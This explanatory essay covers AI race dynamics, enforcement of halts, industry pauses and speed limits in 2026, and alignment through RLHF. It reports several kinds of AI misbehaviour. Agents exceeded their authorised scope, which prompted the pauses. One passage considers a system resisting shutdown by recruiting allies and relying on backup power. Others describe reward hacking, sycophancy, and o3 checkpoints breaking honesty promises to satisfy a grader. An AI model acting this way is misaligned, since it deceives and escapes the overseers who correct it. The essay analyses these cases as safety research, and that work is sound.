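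Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell, the first number is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the inevitability argument assumes that AI developers are in one.

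Now suppose that a developer racing alone may lose control of its own system in its hurry, so its payoff falls from 4 to 2. If B slows, A now does better by slowing too. Once each trusts the other to slow, neither has a reason to race. But both racing is also stable, because a developer who expects the other to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A's best choice depends on *p*, the probability that B slows. Slowing gives A an average of 3*p* and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. If developers are in this second game, those who believe their rivals will never stop have a reason to keep racing, which gives their rivals a reason to race too.

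Grace analyzes a similar game in which a disaster would harm everyone. A side that builds AI loses one unit. If either side builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both lose ten. If only one side builds and there is no disaster, it takes ten units from the other. When the chance of disaster is 50%, each side does best by copying the other. Her payoffs also imply that below 45%, building is better whatever the other side does, and that above 90%, neither side should build even if the other does.

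At the surveyed researchers' estimates of 5–10%, then, this game is an ordinary arms race. But Grace made up the numbers, as she says, and the result depends a lot on how much worse extinction is than defeat. If extinction is a loss of 100 units and defeat by a rival is still a loss of 10, the 45% falls to about 8%. Two people who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether to race if one of them thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction.

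*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this hostility as a variable called enmity, *e*. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity is 0 if teams don't care who succeeds and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

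Suppose nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

*s* = μ/(*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ at 2 and maximum enmity, two teams take every precaution. Five teams would cut their safety to 0.4, a 60% chance of disaster, but halving the enmity would bring that down to 20%.

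This race becomes more dangerous when the teams have more information. For two teams with the same μ and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either's ability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leading team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. This is a problem for anyone who wants competing laboratories to be more open, although inspectors could check whether a rival was racing without publishing how good its researchers were.

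This model doesn't let teams choose not to build AI, so it can't show whether they would. It includes factors people could change, such as how many teams compete and how much they fear each other's success. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

Even a developer whose rival is certain to race may do better by not racing. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts everything into speed. The developer's best response is still to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace doesn't think her models are very good, but the intuitive case for racing usually isn't based on a model.

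### Would rivals refuse?

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in an interview that probably fewer than ten people could slow AI if they agreed to: the heads of laboratories, the leaders of a couple of countries and potentially some people in China. He added that the laboratory heads only want steps that they all take together. Developers would want this in the second game, where each benefits from slowing if the others slow too, but they would also say it if they only wanted an excuse to continue.

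China may be harder to persuade. It rejected Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to a Rest of World headline that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. But Amodei's proposal included chip controls and a caveat about China, so the refusal is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a more equal deal. Grace points out that if China is the only thing keeping the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries do so.

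### Earlier cases of restraint and failure

Human germline editing, which changes genes that children inherit, is an encouraging precedent. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Grace notes that countries with very different cultures have barely pursued the technology, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit deal to avoid it. But a country that edited embryos today would wait decades for any advantage, whereas an AI company can sell a better model within weeks.

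Nuclear arms control is evidence that enemies can agree on limits and check them. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases to see that both sides were complying. However, both countries already had far more warheads than they needed, so they gave up little by scrapping some. Unlike a warhead, an AI model can make its owner billions of dollars and can be stolen by copying its parameters.

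The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. The convention had no inspections, and a biological weapons plant can look much like a vaccine factory.

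A large data centre is far easier to find, so a ban on the biggest training runs would be easier to enforce. A ban on AI *research* would be closer to the biological case, because a few dozen people with a modest number of chips could look for better algorithms in an ordinary office building.

### Counting chips

The main reason to think that governments could enforce a halt is that the supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips. A few governments acting together could cut off the supply or record where each new chip goes. Large training runs are also hard to hide. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellite images can show its cooling equipment and power lines.

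Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the network they were training, and the developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run. The inspectors would rerun short stretches of it to check that the recorded steps led from one fingerprint to the next. They could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a company used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

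Random checks can't find undeclared chips. Companies and governments already own millions of AI chips, smugglers have moved some across borders, and China is building up its own chip industry. The claim that nobody could verify a halt is therefore probably wrong for the largest training runs, but much closer to the truth for small ones.

### How a limit on compute wears away

Small training runs matter more as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a run at a fixed compute limit can achieve after three years what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the same run can achieve what would have taken 1,000 times as much.

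A limit on training compute can delay progress even if gains in efficiency gradually weaken it. Under the limit, those gains alone would raise effective compute 27-fold in three years. If training compute also grew four- to fivefold a year, as it has recently, the increase would be between 1,700-fold and 3,400-fold. On these numbers, three years of progress under the limit would take about 15 months without it. Efficiency might improve more slowly if researchers couldn't test their ideas at full scale, or faster if AI agents took over the research.

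In a passage Grace quotes, Yudkowsky argues that restraint by the most powerful developers only delays the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. He guesses that within two years of the first developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. Grace replies that a couple of years may be worth a great deal, because safety researchers would have more time and governments and public opinion can change quickly. She adds that when regulation or public distaste slows a technology, the delay is often much longer than a year or two.

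### The MIRI treaty

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give MIRI's reasons in *The Problem*. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, but think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it.

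In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft treaty that would restrict both chips and research. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 took. Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips at a declared site where inspectors could monitor it. At typical efficiency, 16 of these chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a smaller hidden cluster would pose little threat at first. People could keep using existing AI systems.

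The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Without that ban, the limits would weaken. With efficiency tripling every year, regulators would have to cut the 16-chip threshold to less than one chip within three years to compensate. The research ban would be the hardest part to enforce because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so enforcement would depend heavily on whistleblowers and spies. The drafters believe the treaty would have been enough to hold off superintelligence if governments had adopted it at the time, though they concede that the political will did not exist.

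### Switching off a system that resists

Governments might have to stop an AI system that is trying to keep running, which Christiano expects to be much harder than people assume. He argues that such a system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then took drastic action, ordinary people might not know whether AI had caused the problem or whether officials or technology companies were abusing it. According to BetaKit, Christiano also sees risks in giving up AI while other companies and countries are using it. Even people who recognised the danger might therefore hesitate.

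Cutting the electricity may not be a quick solution either. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and legally. They focus on the case where a power cut would be most useful, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that officials can identify. Even then, officials might struggle to locate the system, and backup generators or batteries might keep it running. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. If companies didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Governments could remove many of these obstacles, but they would have to start preparing before a system escaped.

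A halt could also fail because of theft. Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, somebody might well leak or steal it or the methods behind it. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his proposal that laboratories pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong.

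thezvi agrees that theft is the bigger problem, and thinks people worry far too much that rivals would simply catch up during a pause. He considers it impossible to protect a model from a hostile state once it is running on commercial cloud services across much of the world. A company that wants to be able to stop later should therefore improve its security before it builds the system it might need to hold back.

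### The case against stopping

Successfully halting AI development could lead to many deaths. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures years or decades sooner, and without it, people who need those cures in the meantime would die. Caution can be deadly, as the ban on strep A vaccine trials shows. Grace replies that companies could still apply existing kinds of AI to medicine, which might provide a good part of the benefit.

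People disagree about how much of the benefit would survive a delay. *AI 2040*, a sequel to the *AI 2027* scenario, recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, and in its scenario the economy still grows by 50% in 2032. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* takes superintelligence seriously but finds these economics absurd. If that criticism is right, supporters of a long delay have to accept that it could be expensive.

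A halt could also concentrate power, because somebody has to decide who may use large clusters. A government with that authority could keep the best systems for its own army and police. This is a serious objection to a badly designed treaty, but it doesn't favour letting AI development continue. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else, and an intelligence explosion could give one company or state that advantage. Joint control by rival governments would reduce the danger from a treaty but slow decisions down.

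The hardest objection to answer is that a halt rewards whoever breaks it, because a cheat can get further ahead the more faithfully other countries comply. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That might deter cheating, but it could also start a war. Chan and colleagues warn that war is a risk even without a treaty, because fear of a rival's decisive lead could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

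Whether a halt can be enforced depends largely on how large a secret project has to be. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a secret training run that needs 1,000 chips at the start of a halt will need only about 37 after three years, and those would fit in a single room.

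## Pauses and speed limits tried and proposed

People use the word "pause" for several different policies. A *ban* lasts until somebody repeals it. A *pause of fixed length* ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned by then. A *conditional pause* ends when there is enough evidence that it is safe to continue, so it could last a week or forever. A *speed limit* lets the work continue but caps how fast companies may use AI to build more capable AI.

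| Policy | What ends it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Repeal | The Casar–Sanders bill to outlaw superintelligent AI; MIRI's draft treaty |
| Pause of fixed length | The calendar | The six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter; OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 |
| Conditional pause | Evidence of safety | Anthropic's former pledge; Anthropic's pauses since August 2026; OpenAI's September 2026 pause and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra |
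| Speed limit | Nothing, since it applies again to each new model | Anthropic's 14-day rule; the 60-to-90-day wait that Dario Amodei wants in law |

### The 2023 letter and the calls for a ban

In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to spend the time agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company stopped, and Musk founded his own AI company that year.

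*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying.

This argument is only half convincing. Better models do make better research subjects, but the signatories also wanted outside audits, which companies could have started setting up in 2023. The argument could also be made in any year, because next year's models will always be more informative than this year's.

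The same institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It called for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, along with strong public support. This is a pause with very demanding conditions for ending it. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would instead outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar describes superintelligent AI as "AI too powerful for humans to control". Nobody knows how to test for that before building the system, so a workable ban would probably need a stand-in such as a limit on training compute.

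### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Most of the pauses in 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised.

OpenAI's first pauses came in August, after the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused internal work on the unreleased GPT-6 Astra wherever that work didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra six days after that run restarted.

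The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to several incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company acknowledged the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

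OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eight weeks after announcing the pause, so at least some of the paused work must have restarted by then. Under the terms it announced, OpenAI itself would decide whether its safeguards were good enough. An outsider can hardly tell whether such a pause ended because the safeguards were good enough or because the company could wait no longer.

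In late September OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, and announced no end date for the decision. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to the company's own tests, in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI moved on to the next version, GPT-6.2, but its launch doesn't by itself show that the company had solved the problem.

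Withholding a model from customers protects them but does little to slow a self-improvement loop, because the loop runs inside the company, where staff may keep using the model. To slow the loop, a rule has to cover internal use.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its later pauses

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early safety policies from large AI companies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's precautions weren't good enough. One of the three was from Anthropic, which had promised since 2023 to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did.

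Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem, since the overall risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do.

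This argument has some merit, because if one careful company stops and the careless ones continue, the world may be no safer. But every company can reason this way, and a promise that lapses whenever a rival is close lapses just when companies are most tempted to cut corners. The old promise also gave rivals a reason to trust Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic then paused some of its work several times anyway. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes how the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

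The largest pause came in the autumn, when Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The release pause will last until Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

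Anthropic continued smaller-scale internal research and development during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and related work, and it is moving more than 100 others. These moves may slow capability research more than the delay does, because they take people off that research for as long as they stay in their new jobs.

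Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial". That's fair commercially. At the industry's trend of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points, and in September only two points separated the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But six weeks is very little time for solving alignment.

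### Amodei's two essays

In a September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face incident had shown him what badly aligned agents could do together. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

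He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

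Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei linked the plan to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. He uses that phrase to mean building AI at a rate that keeps it safe while delivering its benefits. Unlike the 2023 signatories, he doesn't want companies to stop training.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally, or releasing it. Government bodies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Finally, the authorities could block the training or deployment of any model that was too capable for the safety and security measures around it.

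That last element is effectively a conditional pause. Amodei nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can build it safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong. thezvi also wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. That is a good question, because such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states and leave only his other two reasons.

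Amodei sees recursive self-improvement as a spectrum rather than something a company is either doing or not. One end includes things companies have done for years, such as using a model to write code that filters data. The other end is *full* recursive self-improvement, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to do.

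He proposes that after a company trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself for models that advance the frontier. During those two weeks, it may still use a new model for safety and security research once it has checked that internal use is safe.

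### How many rounds fit in a year

If a company needs *b* days to build each new model and must then wait *w* days before using it to build the next, the number of rounds it can complete in a year is

365 / (*b* + *w*)

The table uses three invented building times. The first is roughly realistic today, when a training run alone can take three months.

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
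|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 365 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

However quickly a company builds its models, a wait of *w* days limits it to 365/*w* rounds a year, which is about 26 with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. The wait therefore has the largest effect when AI has made building much faster, which is the case people fear most. At today's speed, a 60-day wait would cut the number of rounds by a third. If AI had shortened the building time to ten days, the same wait would cut it by 86%. The wait would also set a minimum generation time, which rules out growth to infinity in a finite time.

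A waiting period between models doesn't limit how much each new model improves on the last, so progress could still be fast. Four rounds would multiply ability by about five if each model were one and a half times as good as the one before, and by 10,000 if each were ten times as good.

The formula may also exaggerate the slowdown, because engineers can use older AI systems to work on the next model during the wait. The cap applies only to a chain in which each model helps build its successor. A company developing several models at once could therefore make more improvements in total, though no single chain could grow faster.

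The proposal's effect would depend heavily on the meaning of "significantly greater". A company could double its system's ability through 18 successive updates of 4% each, none of them significant on its own. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each update with the last model that had completed its wait. The exemption for safety research is another possible gap, since safety work can improve a product. For example, safety researchers helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, which developers now use to make chatbots more useful.

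Even so, the waiting period is easier to check than most proposals because it depends on a date. An evaluator with access to a company's records could see which model its researchers were using.

### Is it enough?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how much delay Anthropic's own rule would create. If six more generations of Claude lie between the start of full self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop it, waits of 14 days per generation would add up to 84 days. Häggström, a mathematician, considers six generations a generous assumption and calls the offer lame.

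In September Amodei wrote that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment. Over Häggström's six generations, a 60-day wait per generation would add 360 days, and a 90-day wait about 18 months. So the proposed law might provide roughly the time Amodei thinks is needed, but Anthropic's voluntary rule provides less than a quarter of even the lower figure. But Amodei presents the rule as a small experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen it.

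Two weeks also seems short for learning what a new model is like. METR's review of research at Anthropic took 78 days, and its staff still disagreed about the result. That review examined the pace of research rather than the safety of one model, but it gives some idea of how long a careful outside review takes.

Häggström's deeper objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He thinks a company that might be about to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander argued against it in *Against SURA*, and thezvi and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote replies in its favour.

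### Rivals, incumbents and regulators

The usual reason for not stopping alone is that rivals will continue, and they did continue during Anthropic's delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree.

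If only some companies wait, how far they fall behind depends on the length of the wait. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each model and stops all work on the next one during the wait. It would lose about 38 days of progress a year with a 14-day wait, and about 156 with a 90-day wait. If American companies waited 90 days and Chinese ones didn't wait, a lead of 6 to 12 months would disappear in 14 to 28 months. In practice the lead would probably last longer, because work with older models could continue. Export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to keep, might also slow Chinese companies. thezvi thinks the American lead is bigger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up.

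Based on these numbers, the fear of rivals seems to be a weak argument against a short wait and a fairly strong one against a long wait that only one country adopts. Anthropic could probably wait more than 14 days without falling behind, though how much more depends on how close its American competitors are.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan would benefit the companies already ahead. As Freedom Bunker reports his argument, the rules would apply to laboratories that can afford large legal teams, so those laboratories would end up writing the rules and shutting everyone else out. Established companies do often gain from expensive regulation, but Amodei's principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would have nothing to comply with until it caught up. A waiting period would also hurt the leader most, because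 it would have to hold back a better model while others narrowed the gap. The cost of audits and embedded evaluators, however, would fall hardest on a new company that had just reached the frontier.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. Chan and colleagues share some of this concern, since a badly written law could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Amodei answers that the authorities should have to follow clearly defined procedures before blocking a model. A fixed waiting period leaves officials little room for favouritism, although the power to extend it would restore some of it. Officials could also hold back a harmless model by mistake.

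thezvi has the opposite worry, that the regulators would achieve too little. He thinks a company that wanted to game a risk report could do so easily, and notes that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law alongside the policy it really follows. He also says that the laboratories haven't given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. If he's right, the first step of Amodei's plan is already in some trouble, and the speed limit depends on it. Without good access, evaluators can't tell which model a company is using for its research.

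### OpenAI's ceilings and the proposals of Chan and colleagues

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, which amounts to a series of conditional pauses. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

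Altman and Brockman's reasoning goes further than Amodei's in one respect. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they think even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its intelligence went too far beyond what people understand. Alignment alone would then not justify unlimited progress.

The proposal is much vaguer about enforcement. It relies on agreement between laboratories, and leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a company could stay under a perplexity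 limit while making its models much better at reasoning. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests, which would have to do most of the measuring.

Chan and colleagues suggest a more direct speed limit, a cap on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. This would cover an enormous gain from a single round, which a waiting period misses. But it would need a reliable measure of capability, and METR is already struggling to measure the best models. A waiting period needs only a rough measure, to decide which models it applies to.

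Most of Chan and colleagues' other proposals are meant to make later limits possible. They want companies to report standard figures to governments, such as the share of their research done by AI. Independent inspectors might work inside the companies, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. Governments would develop ways to pause particular research workloads in a data centre without shutting down the rest. They would also develop ways to verify compliance with an agreement before anyone signs one. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare all this before an intelligence explosion begins.

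### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

Governments had agreed to much less by December 2026. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it's voluntary and no court can enforce it. It contains no ban, pause or speed limit, though its auditors could check compliance if Congress later passed one.

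Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. Chan and colleagues recommend this kind of incident sharing to build confidence between rivals. Sharing reports could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither country has promised the other to slow its AI development.

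## Whether a more intelligent system can be kept to human preferences

Pauses and speed limits only provide more time, which Amodei wants companies to use for alignment. Even with plenty of time, they would have to build a system much more intelligent than people that still does what people want, and ensure that every system it helps to build does too. How hard that is depends partly on the meaning of "what people want".

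### Three meanings of "preferences"

A person's preferences can be what they choose, what they say they want, or what they would want if they were well informed. Suppose a man tells his AI assistant to order wholemeal pasta for dinner because he wants to eat healthily. When he orders for himself, he nearly always picks pizza. He also doesn't know that he has coeliac disease, which makes wheat harmful to him. An assistant that follows his choices orders pizza, one that follows his words orders pasta, and one that follows what he would want if he were well informed orders rice.

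The third assistant gives him the best dinner, but it is the hardest to control. It has to know things about him that he doesn't, and it overrules him whenever it thinks he would agree if he knew more. It could refuse to switch off for the same reason. Corrigibility therefore fits best with the second meaning, at least when people say "stop".

Following a group's preferences is even harder than following one person's. If one person ranks three policies A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A system designed to follow the majority would have no best option. Even if a system did exactly what each person asked, people could lose influence as competition pushed them to hand over decisions, though that would be a different problem from disobedience.

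### How preferences enter training

As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, developers convert human preferences into a *reward model* and then train a language model to produce answers that people prefer. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it usually works like this:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons.
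2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is close to 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).
3. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from how the model wrote before.

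By this formula, people should prefer an answer with a one-point lead 73% of the time and one with a two-point lead 88% of the time.

The comparisons record which answer a rater picked, often after a brief look, and this doesn't exactly match any of the three kinds of preference. Suppose a certain kind of mistake is hard to spot, and raters pick a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one 60% of the time. The reward model will score the wrong answer about 0.4 points higher, and the third step will train the language model to write more answers like it.

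Booth explains in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made chatbots much less likely to give racist or misogynistic replies, but also made some of them "pathologically agreeable", to the point of reinforcing users' delusions.

Making a language model more intelligent doesn't by itself stop it from exploiting the reward model used to train it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, reports that a larger reward model is harder to exploit, but that making the language model larger doesn't reduce the problem. Penalizing the language model for drifting from its original behavior doesn't solve it either, because the penalty only has the same effect as stopping the training early.

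Replacing the human raters with an automatic score removes their mistakes but not the basic difficulty. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game, which gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored higher than human players.

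### Does the system aim at the score?

The boat's behaviour earned a high score, but nothing suggests that the agent had a concept of a score. A more capable system could work out that something is grading it and then choose whatever will score well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, nobody can distinguish this system from an aligned one by watching what it does.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish an aligned model from one that aims at the score. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. They then put each copy in a situation where it could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.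 An aligned model should do what it believes the leadership values, while a model that aims at the score should do what it believes the grader rewards.

The models came from two points in a training run of OpenAI's o3. The later model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when they said it wanted honesty. The earlier model did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on.

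This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a system to treat high grades as a goal, but it has limits. The models had received no safety training, so they weren't the product OpenAI sold, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Højmark and colleagues doubt that safety training would reliably remove that goal, because a model that correctly predicts what its graders will reward will score well in safety training too.

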